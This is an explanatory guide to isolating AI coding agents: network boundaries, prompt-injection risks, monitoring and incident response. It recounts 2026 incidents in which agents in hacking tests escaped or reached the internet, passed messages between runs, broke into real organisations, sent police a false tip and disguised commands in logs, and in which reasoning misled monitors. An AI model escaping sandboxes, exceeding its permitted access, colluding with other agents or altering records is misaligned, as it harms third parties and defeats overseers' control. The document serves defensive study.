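A passing score also doesn't mean that a limit will hold. Under the taxonomy's rules, a 2 each for files, network and passwords is enough to count data theft as "addressed". The TechRadar piece tries to score the sandbox from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had published too little to determine most of the scores, but the network limit, which failed, appeared to earn a 2.

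AISI's protocol classifies isolation separately by the tools the model may use, how well the host is protected and which outside systems the model can reach, without giving an overall score. The technical lead and a responsible senior person then decide what each test needs. The bug-fixing company could do the same and use a question from Fahmy's scale to check whether a program inside the sandbox could ignore each limit on its list.

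## Deciding what may cross the boundary

A virtual machine for each bug separates the ten agents from the company's other computers, but the company still has to decide what the agents may send and receive. Each connection that helps an agent fix bugs could also leak private code or bring in a stranger's instructions.

### What an agent loses offline

An agent with no outside connection can read the code, edit it and run the tests. It can't do any of the following:

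- install new packages, or newer versions of those already in its sandbox
- read current documentation, even if a package has changed since the model's training
- search for an error message that someone else has already explained
- use outside services, such as the bug tracker or a payment provider's test system
- ask a customer what they clicked, or find out that another agent has just fixed the same fault

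How much output the company loses by keeping the agents offline depends on the work. If one fix in five needs a new package, one of the five fixes the agents make each hour would stall. But the person who spends five minutes checking each new package could also copy it into the sandbox, so the company would lose much less than a fifth of its output.

Anthropic has decided that broad access is worth the risk for its own staff. Its account of how it contains Claude describes giving the model enough access that it could take down an internal service, which Anthropic says it would have immediately rejected a year earlier. It reports that its developers are more productive as a result, but this is a vendor's judgement of its own product, and other companies can't tell from it how much they would gain.

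The bug-fixing company can measure the gain itself. It could take 100 bugs that its engineers have already fixed, restore the old code, and run the same model on each bug twice, once offline and once connected. If the agent fixes b bugs only when connected and c bugs only when offline, connection raises the success rate by (b − c)/n, where n is the number of bugs. The standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

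With b = 15 and c = 3, the gain is 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 4, so the true gain is probably between 4 and 20 points. The company should then repeat the test with narrower connections. If a local copy of the usual packages recovers 10 of the 12 points, live access adds only about two more.

The connected agent mustn't be able to find the engineers' original fix, or the test will measure copying. Web research benchmarks can't replace this test, because their questions are chosen to require web access, while many bugs can be fixed from the code alone.

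### Data going out and instructions coming in

Restricting what leaves the sandbox may not restrict what enters it. Suppose staff use a memory stick to bring bug reports to an offline agent. The agent can't send code over a network, but if it follows an instruction planted in a report, it could write a harmful "fix" that somebody later releases. An agent that reads only trusted material has no planted instructions to follow, but it could still copy a password into an outgoing message by mistake.

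Most network connections carry traffic both ways, so even a request for a package can carry data out, and the reply can contain text that misleads the model or code that the computer will run. OpenAI lists malware, vulnerable code and content with licence restrictions among the risks of internet access. These can all do damage even if the agent never follows a planted instruction.

Some connections carry data in only one direction. A read-only folder lets an agent receive material without sending anything, and a log that it can write to but not read lets it send material without receiving any. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack, a technology news site, that sandboxes for high-security tests normally sit behind a hardware data diode, a device that passes data only one way.

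### From no network to open access

With the network off, the agents can fix any bug for which the sandbox already holds everything they need. A planted instruction could still make them ruin their working copy of the code. The company should also check what "off" blocks. Even at None, the strictest of three network settings for Claude Code's cloud sessions, some traffic bypasses the allowlist, according to Anthropic. A session can still reach GitHub through a separate proxy, use any enabled connectors, and contact any server for which someone has stored a key.

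A frozen local copy of packages and documentation lets the agents build programs and look up functions without sending requests outside. The copy may still contain harmful material, but staff have time to check it, and an attacker can't change it afterwards. The main drawback is that the copy goes out of date, so agents may miss a recent security fix. Keirstead recommends that agents request packages from people or other agents outside the sandbox, who then put them in a read-only location.

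Some coding products already use stored copies. OpenAI's Codex searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted instructions, but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Claude Code's cloud service can save a snapshot of a sandbox once the packages are installed and reuse that snapshot for about a week.

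An allowlist of destinations, enforced by a proxy, lets an agent fetch a package nobody anticipated or read current documentation. It also brings back a risk, because the agent can use anything those destinations offer. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the local version's built-in proxy decides what to allow by the name of the requested server and doesn't examine encrypted traffic. A company that wants to check the contents would need its own proxy.

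Ready-made lists can be much broader than one company needs. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions has more than 100 entries, and one covers every address under amazonaws.com, which Amazon's cloud customers use for their own storage and programs. The bug-fixing company could replace this list with a few named servers.

Read-only fetching limits the kinds of request an agent can make. It suits an agent that has to read many websites but never needs to fill in a form. It doesn't fully stop leaks, because a request to read a page can carry data in its address. One remedy, in an example from Meta, is to let a travel assistant open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, and none that it has composed itself. The pages an agent reads can still contain planted instructions.

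To use a private service, such as the bug tracker, an agent needs a password or key. A separate service can hold the key so that the agent never sees it and a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it. Willison describes a version of this from Deno, a software company. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, and a proxy outside replaces it with the real key when a request goes to the right server. Anthropic's cloud service offers something similar.

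The agent can still misuse the access the key provides. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class for its user. The agent had legitimate access to the booking system, so no sandbox would have stopped it. The booking system should have checked whose reservation it was.

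A service that holds keys can enforce some of these limits. Anthropic's GitHub proxy gives a session access only to the projects attached to it and refuses requests to delete a branch (a separate line of work on the code). But it doesn't limit which branches the agent can change, so the company would have to protect the main version of its code through GitHub's own settings. Storing a key also opens a connection to the server that accepts it, even if that server isn't on the allowlist, so whoever adds keys can widen the boundary.

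Open internet access allows every online task, including ones nobody planned for. It also means the agent may send any private data it can read to any server, and any page it visits may contain instructions aimed at it. Open access makes most sense for an agent that holds nothing private, controls nothing important and works in a disposable sandbox.

### How coding products start out

The main coding products differ a lot in their default network settings, according to their documentation from 2026:

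| Product | Network access by default | How a user can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's computer | Off for commands; searches use a stored index | Approve a command or change the settings |
| Codex in the cloud | Open during setup, then off | Change the settings of the environment |
| Claude Code on a developer's computer | No sandbox until someone turns it on; then no permitted domains | Approve each new domain |
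| Claude Code in the cloud | An allowlist that includes package servers | Add domains or choose full access |
| Cursor in the cloud | Open | Nothing to widen, but teams can restrict it |

The default in the last row comes from Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, which also states that Cursor's cloud agent runs all its commands without approval. This default is convenient for a public project but a poor starting point for private code. Codex's cloud default is closest to what the bug-fixing company needs, though an agent that finds midway that it needs another package will have to stop.

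Users can also open more than they intend. If a developer turns on network access for local Codex commands, those commands get unrestricted access unless the developer also turns on a separate proxy feature. In the local version of Claude Code, approving a domain adds it to the allowed list for future commands, so one careless approval can affect later tasks. Anthropic says that in auto mode, the agent names the servers a command needs and the automated checker reviews them. This saves the user a prompt but leaves the decision to a checker that sometimes makes mistakes.

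### Two rules about combinations

Connections that are each acceptable alone may be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction to the agent and the external connection sends the private data out.

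Users can create this combination without noticing, because they often add tools one at a time. A single tool may be enough. Willison cites a GitHub connector that could read both private projects and reports filed by anyone, and could publish proposed changes.

Willison doesn't think a filter for planted instructions solves the problem, and calls catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who files 20 bug reports has a 64% chance that at least one works. Models have probably become harder to fool since he wrote that in June 2025. At the 0.09% attack success rate that Trajectory Labs measured against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, an attacker would need about 770 attempts for a 50% chance of success. But a low average doesn't rule out a rare trick that works nearly every time,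 and nobody can be sure that a test has included it.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers sabotage. It widens the trifecta's private data condition to include access to sensitive systems, and its external communication condition to include changing things. The Rule of Two covers an attack in which a planted instruction makes an agent wipe the customer database, because the agent reads untrusted text, has access to a sensitive system and changes it. The trifecta doesn't cover this attack because no data reaches the attacker.

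The ten bug-fixing agents break both rules, so the company has to remove one element or supervise the agents.

The company could try to remove the untrusted content. Meta's example of an internal coding agent does this by filtering everything the agent reads by author. The company could have an engineer rewrite every bug report, which would take 15 minutes an hour for five reports at three minutes each. But packages and documentation also come from strangers, so staff would have to vet those too.

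Removing private data would work for an open-source project, whose code is public, but the company's agents have to read its private code to fix it.

The outside connection is the easiest part for the company to remove. The agents would work offline and hand each finished fix to a person for review before it goes anywhere. This breaks up the lethal trifecta, but it satisfies the Rule of Two only if edits inside a disposable sandbox don't count as changing things. If they do count, the company has to rely on the rule's exception for supervised agents. Either way, a planted instruction could still produce a bad fix, which the reviewer would have to catch.

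In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison raises a different objection to Meta's rule. He argues that combining untrusted input with the power to change things is unsafe, even without access to private data or sensitive systems. For example, an agent with no private data could follow a planted instruction to publish a harmful package. Meta might reply that the account used to publish packages is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. That reply seems reasonable, but it makes the rule depend on how broadly someone interprets "sensitive". Meta also says that the rule isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent could delete a failing test without any attacker being involved.

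An agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. Meta allows an agent to start with internet access, then switch permanently to working with private systems with outside communication disabled. At the bug-fixing company, an agent could research an error online before it receives any source code, then go offline to make the repair. Something outside the agent must enforce the switch, and the agent mustn't go back online with the code still in its memory or files. The agent may also carry a planted instruction into the offline phase, so the fix still needs review.

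### Permitted services as part of the boundary

An allowlist restricts which servers an agent can reach, but not what it can do on them. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them to reach the model. According to InfoQ (2026), an outside party then disclosed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. The destination check worked as designed, but it was a mistake to assume that every request to a trusted server was safe. Anthropic changed the design so that a proxy accepts only the session's own credentials.

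The company should therefore ask what an agent can do on each permitted service, whose accounts it can use there, and who else can read what it leaves there. A package server may accept uploads as well as downloads, and a code-hosting site may let anyone post comments. The service may also have flaws of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI found that the weak point in its sandboxes was the server that supplied them with packages.

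CoSAI recommends treating every permitted channel, including the connection to the model, as a possible way out for data. The company can't close the connection to the model unless it runs the model itself, but it can turn off features the agents don't need. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, connector traffic travels through Anthropic's servers rather than the sandbox's network. Anthropic advises users to turn off any connector they don't need.

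Agents in separate sandboxes can pass data or instructions to each other without a network connection if one can write to a store that the other reads. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a case in which agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared cache of downloaded packages, and the instructions changed what the other agents did. Green compares this to a computer worm, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can pass it on.

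If all ten agents can write to the same cache, an instruction planted in one bug report could affect the other nine repairs, even though each agent runs in its own virtual machine. The company could prevent this by making the shared cache read-only and giving each agent a private writable cache that the company deletes along with the agent's virtual machine.

To find less obvious links, someone can list who can write to each store and who can read it, then draw an arrow from every writer to every reader. The bug tracker, for example, may have arrows in both directions between customers and all ten agents. An agent reads untrusted content if a chain of arrows leads to it from a stranger, even if every message passes through another agent first. The agent can communicate externally if a chain leads from it to a stranger.

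### A way out for results and logs

A perfectly sealed sandbox would be useless, because nobody could collect the finished fix. Even a sealed, deterministic computation has to deliver its output. A useful sandbox needs at least one way out, and if a person copies the result out by hand, that person is part of the way out.

The company can still limit how much comes out. A message limited to "passed" or "failed" can carry little stolen data, but it can't deliver a bug fix. A changed file can contain the fix, but it can also hide a password or harmful code. A full log of 60 actions helps a reviewer see what went wrong, but it may contain much of the private code the agent read. Better supervision can therefore let more private data leave the sandbox.

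OpenAI's Codex doesn't export detailed logs by default. If a company turns export on, the text of users' prompts stays out of the logs unless the company chooses to include it. The bug-fixing company probably should export logs, since it wants to see what unattended agents did, but it should send them to a server it controls. Claude Code's default cloud allowlist includes the address where Datadog, a monitoring service, receives logs. That entry is useful to Datadog's customers, but for other companies it only adds another route by which data could leave.

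Reading an agent's logs also carries risks. Willison notes that an agent can pass on stolen information by loading an image or giving the user a link to click. The company's log viewer should therefore show plain text, without loading images or making links clickable. If a second AI model checks the logs for problems, it may also come across planted instructions, so it shouldn't be able to change anything.

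CoSAI recommends logs that an agent can't alter, and a way to detect whether anyone else has altered them. Agents should also be unable to read one another's logs. Otherwise the logs would be another shared store through which agents could pass information.

### Connections for the ten agents

The company can now choose the narrowest connection that meets each need. A sensible rule is that neither the agent nor the engineer waiting for its work may widen a connection alone, because both have a reason to approve the change.

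| Need | Narrowest connection | What the company gives up | Who may widen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | A fresh copy of one project, without passwords | Fixes that span several projects | The project's lead engineer |
| Usual packages | A read-only store that staff refresh every week | Updates less than a week old, unless urgent | The person who runs the store |
| A new package | A request to a person, who checks it and adds it to the store | About five minutes per request | The person who runs the store |
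| Documentation | A read-only copy, refreshed with the packages | Pages outside the copy | The person who runs the store |
| Web search | None at first; a stored index if tests show a clear gain | Answers to unusual errors | The head of security |
| Bug reports | Software copies one report into each sandbox | The rest of the customer's history | The head of customer support |
| Questions and replies to customers | A draft that staff read before sending | Instant answers | The heads of support and security together |
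| The finished fix | A proposed change in a review queue | Automatic merging | The lead engineer and the head of security together |
| Logs | A write-only connection to the company's own log server | Agents that learn from one another's logs | The head of security |
| The AI model | One address, with only the company's credentials | The vendor's extra tools | The head of security |
| Other agents | None | Shared discoveries, and some duplicated work | The head of security |

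Under this design, the agents still have untrusted text and private code, but they can send data only to the log server, the model's vendor or a person. The design should also remove many of the 48 requests an hour that remained after sandboxing, since the agents can no longer ask for access to dozens of outside servers. The company loses the most in search and teamwork. It can measure that loss by repeating the test on 100 old bugs, adding those connections one at a time.

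The last column also needs technical enforcement. In the local version of Claude Code, managed settings can stop developers from adding network domains, but developers can still list commands that run outside the sandbox. In the cloud version, an administrator can share a standard environment that members can't edit, but can't impose one allowlist on the environments that members create. A company that wants to control every outgoing connection could run the sessions on its own machines, so that traffic leaves through its own network.

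## Checking the isolation and responding when it fails

The company's list of connections describes the intended sandbox, but a misconfiguration or a sandbox escape can still let an agent out. An agent needs no special skill to use a connection left open by mistake, and the company can find most such connections before a run by trying them itself. It can't test for a flaw that nobody has discovered, so it also needs other barriers, alarms and someone who will stop the run.

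### Testing the boundary before each run

The company should start a sandbox exactly as it would for real work, then run a short program inside it that tries connections that ought to fail. Reading the settings isn't enough, because the reader may make the same mistake as the person who wrote them. The program could try to reach the customer database, another agent's virtual machine and a server the company owns on the open internet. It should also send each permitted service a request the service ought to refuse, such as an upload to the read-only package store. If any of these attempts succeeds, the agent's run doesn't start.

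A connection from the sandbox can fail even when the boundary doesn't block it, for example because the company's outside server is switched off. The company should therefore run the same program on an ordinary computer at the same time, and count the test as passed only if the connections work there and fail inside the sandbox.

The program can look for links between agents by leaving a harmless marker everywhere one sandbox can write, then searching for it from a second sandbox. If the marker turns up in a place that isn't on the company's list of shared stores, the list is incomplete.

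Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models' hacking ability to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A single check isn't enough because the surrounding environment changes. OpenAI warns that gaps in isolation often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

To look for unknown flaws, Anthropic asks the same organisations to let the model try to escape. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with no internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds.

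A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. If each attempt has a 3% chance of succeeding, there is about a 5% chance that 100 attempts all fail. At that rate, 1,000 runs in which the agent tried equally hard would produce an average of 30 escapes. Anthropic therefore recommends long testing before evaluations with hundreds or thousands of runs.

Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The bug-fixing company can't know in advance whether every bug is fixable, but it can give its agents an approved way to give up. An agent that lacks a package it needs should be able to report this and stop.

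| Check | Against misconfiguration | Against escape |
|---|---|---|
| Test connections from inside before every run | Finds most open routes | Finds only flaws that someone already knows |
| Enforce limits where the agent can't change them | Keeps the agent from making a mistake worse | Forces the agent to defeat a second system |
| List shared stores | Finds links nobody intended | Shows where an escaped agent could leave data or instructions |
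| Set alarms for unexpected traffic | Reveals an open route when the agent first uses it | May catch the attempt, or the first step after it |
| Name someone who can stop a run | Limits how long the agent uses the route | Limits how far the agent gets |

The barriers should also fail independently. If the proxy, the logs and the alarm are all on one server, an agent that takes over that server defeats all three.

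### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no direct internet connection. They were taking a test of hacking ability, in sandboxes that could fetch software packages from an internal server. That permitted service became a route out, and also a link between runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings:

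| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others through the package server, and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders trace it to an evaluation that is using the server for messages and as a way to reach other machines. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
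| July 4–5 | The server goes down under the agents' traffic. Responders discover that the agents have had administrator control of it, take it offline and cancel their credentials. |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume after repairs. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up a new way to exchange messages. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
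| July 19 | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and stops the evaluations. |

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, mostly covers July 7 to 13, because OpenAI launched the first of the relevant runs on July 7. Both investigations date the attack on Hugging Face itself from July 11. The alarm on July 19 gave no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. The connection became clear the next day, when the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

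Discovery therefore came 55 days after the warning in late May and 23 days after the alarm in June. The response to the June alarm seems the more serious failure, because responders already knew that agents in separate runs were exchanging messages and trying to reach other machines. They had traced the activity to a particular evaluation, but had not established that it was safe to let it continue.

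As OpenAI acknowledges, this is easier to see afterwards. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, so an engineer on call would have had some reason to consider the alarm normal. For the same reason, the company shouldn't leave that engineer to decide whether to stop the run. Someone should write down beforehand which signals will end it, including contact between separate sandboxes.

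OpenAI responded faster to the crash in July, perhaps because a broken server is a familiar emergency. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported a flaw to the server's developer. But the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered, and the evaluations resumed with a package server that the agents could still reach. The repairs fixed particular flaws, but OpenAI still assumed that this server could safely be part of the boundary. After July 20, OpenAI removed it from the environment.

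In May, the agents left messages using access that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so the link between runs didn't depend on a flaw. METR adds that the server wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Leaving a marker from one sandbox and looking for it from another would have exposed the link before any agent used it.

METR reports that by the end, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

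### Models that believed they were offline, or claimed to

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs of hacking tests, Claude models had used an open internet connection to break into the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, and neither company knew. The models therefore did not have to escape from the environments to reach the internet. Anthropic later concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

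The consequences varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

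In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Giving the model an approved way to abandon the task might have helped a lot.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models appeared to believe that everything they met was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

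Both explanations can be true. The models' reasoning was worse than Anthropic first thought, but the models would have had no real systems to attack if the connection had been closed. A test from inside the sandbox would very probably have found the open connection, since the models found it without exploiting any flaw in the sandbox.

The false statement about the internet may have made matters worse, because it gave the models a reason to discount what they saw. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies when the configuration is wrong, but it doesn't block access, so the company should use it only in addition to a barrier that does.

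### Runs connected on purpose

AISI had a different kind of incident, because it had deliberately given models internet access during hacking tests. It reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

A connection test would have found nothing wrong, because the connection was supposed to be open. The mistake was to assume that a model with internet access and without its usual safeguards would keep to its task. AISI enabled internet access as standard practice at the time but no longer does.

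The safety of AISI's and Anthropic's tests should be compared by the number of incidents per connected run. AISI's 10 in 122 is such a rate, because all of its runs were connected. Anthropic's 6 in 141,006 covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and many of those sandboxes may have been closed as intended, so the lower figure doesn't show that Anthropic's tests were safer.

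Models also overreached outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around data restrictions, or evaded limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier ones and says the real-world impact was minimal.

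In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions forbade steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

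Claude sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took longer to find other incidents, about three months for the earliest of its first three and about seven months for the one from January. OpenAI found the attack on Hugging Face nine days after it started.

The bug-fixing company can't count on its victims to tell it sooner. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. Records of the runs existed the whole time, but nobody had looked at the relevant ones.

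### Four thousand years of reading

A company that stops approving actions in advance still has to review them, and it tends to do so afterward, by reading logs. A person who spent one minute on each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would need about 2,350 hours, or a little over one working year of 2,000 hours. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which would take about 4,000 working years to read at the same speed. A minute is also far too short, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

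Anthropic searched the transcripts in two automated stages instead. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. A person spending a minute on each would have needed 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

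Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but less so than you might expect from the size of the search. A method that misses half of all serious incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. The people who designed this search also knew what the four incidents looked like. A better test would plant a few dozen harmless imitations of different kinds, including some they hadn't seen.

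A search can also fail because it never opens the right file. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to locate the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while collecting transcripts for METR. To avoid this, the company should count its logs against an independent record, such as the number of virtual machines it started. If it started 40 and has 38 logs, two are missing.

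An agent's reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The checker in auto mode, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, though it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

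Agents may even alter the record. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agent had disguised which command it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each investigation used. The difference matters less if the company running the agents records commands and network traffic outside the sandbox, where the agents can't edit them.

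Even an accurate monitor creates work for people. If one transcript in a thousand triggers a false alarm, 481 million transcripts produce 481,000 false alarms, which would take one person about four working years to review at a minute each. Anthropic had a similar problem with the environments in which it trains models. By spring 2026, problems were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false positives. This could be another case of approval fatigue, or the warnings may just have been hard to judge.

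Outside investigators have the same difficulty. For METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The bug-fixing company has much less to read. At five fixes an hour, it gets 40 logs a day, and reading each for ten minutes would take one person almost seven hours. It could have a monitor read all of them and a person read the flagged ones, plus two or three chosen at random. Network records should need even less reading. The agents are permitted only a handful of destinations, so ordinary software can raise an alarm about any other without judging the agent's intent. If they had open internet access, every unfamiliar address would need to be judged.

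Anthropic's new monitor works during the run instead of afterwards. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because a blocked agent that keeps running can look for another way. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor in real time.

### Stopping, disconnecting or continuing

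When an alarm goes off, the company can let the agents continue, cut their connections or stop them. It usually has to choose before it knows whether the alarm is real. Let p be the probability that it is, H the harm if the company does nothing, a the share of that harm an option would prevent, and C the cost of the option. The best choice is the one with the lowest value of

p(1 − a)H + C

Suppose a leak of the source code would cost the company $1 million. Stopping all ten agents for an hour costs $1,000 in delayed work and prevents all the harm. Disconnecting them costs $300, because they can do some work offline, but prevents only 80% of the harm. The company should let the agents continue if the chance of a real problem is below about 1 in 2,700, disconnect them if it is between that and about 1 in 290, and stop them if it is higher.

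The dollar figures are invented, but they probably lead to the right conclusion for routine bug fixing. An hour's delay costs little, so an alarm that nobody can explain is reason enough to stop. If this would mean stopping five times a day, the company should repair the alarm or narrow the boundary rather than teach its staff to ignore the alarm.

Continuing makes sense when someone has found a specific harmless cause and checked it. For example, an engineer may have added a documentation server that morning and forgotten to update the alarm.

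Disconnecting the agents is a suitable response to a possible leak when the boundary itself still seems sound. But an agent disconnected halfway through a task may be unable to finish it, and OpenAI's figures suggest that agents with tasks they can't finish are the most likely to start probing their surroundings. A company that disconnects its agents should therefore end any task that needs the connection and let only the others continue.

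If an agent has gained control of something outside its sandbox, or if nobody knows how it got a connection, the company should stop the run. It can't rely on disconnecting the agent when the agent may control the mechanism for doing so. The company should also stop the run if several agents have exchanged instructions through a shared store, since any still running may act on them.

Stopping every agent can take longer than expected. OpenAI stopped the active evaluations on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It then found another version from that family still running and shut it down on July 29. The company should keep a list of every running agent, every key it holds and every copy of its instructions, so that it is clear what has to be stopped. It should also preserve the logs and storage before deleting any virtual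 machine, or it may never learn what happened.

Any engineer on duty should be able to stop a run without asking permission. Restarting it should require a second person who isn't waiting for the results.

### Conditions for restarting

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause, with the live monitor in place and the high-risk tests moved to stronger isolation. The external ones had also resumed by the end of August, under the new rules for testers.

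For several weeks, Anthropic also paused the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Most of the training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better version of the monitor. Human review was again limiting how quickly the agents could go back to work.

After the July incident, OpenAI set conditions specific to each kind of work. Before re-enabling a model, it requires restrictions on the environment, the network and the prompts, as well as monitoring and review. It didn't automatically clear lower-risk hacking tests to restart, and the test that led to the intrusion was still disabled as of its August report. It also stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

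OpenAI's later pauses were broader. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident it has additional safeguards.

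In October, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. When Anthropic tested its updated blocking tools, they stopped all the reported cases. This test is a sensible minimum, but a tool can pass it by recognising only those cases.

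Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. An outsider could verify that a tester runs a connection test before every evaluation. It is harder to verify that a company is "confident", or that its monitoring is "reliable", unless someone first says how many planted incidents the monitoring must catch. A company that sets that number only after the pause has begun will be under pressure to choose one it can already meet.

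The bug-fixing company could write its conditions before anything goes wrong:

- Someone has found the cause, or the company has removed the connection involved.
- The test from inside the sandbox now includes that connection, and the connection fails.
- A harmless repeat of the event sets off the alarm and ends the task.
- The company has replaced every key the agents could have read.
- Someone who isn't waiting for the agents' work has agreed to the restart.

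Under the first of these, OpenAI might still have restarted on July 7, since it had found and blocked a cause. The third would have been harder to meet, because a harmless message between sandboxes would have had to set off an alarm and end the run.

The visible burden of the pauses is mostly time and staff. Even before the incidents, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they returned to their old roles, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping altogether.

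Pausing tests also makes it harder for companies to find out what a model can do before they release it. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations in October and moved others offline, where a model may behave differently than it would on the real web. But a pause also gives people time for checks they can't otherwise keep up with. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

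## What isolation can guarantee in principle

After an incident, a company can close the connection that let the agent out, but others may still be open, and tests find only those that somebody thought to look for. A sandbox whose design ruled out every leak would be better, and computer scientists have been asking since the early 1970s whether anyone could build one.

### A program that leaks nothing

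Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program is confined if it can't pass information to any program except the one that called it. In the bug-fixing company's case, the agent corresponds to that program, and whoever planted an instruction in a bug report hopes to receive the data.

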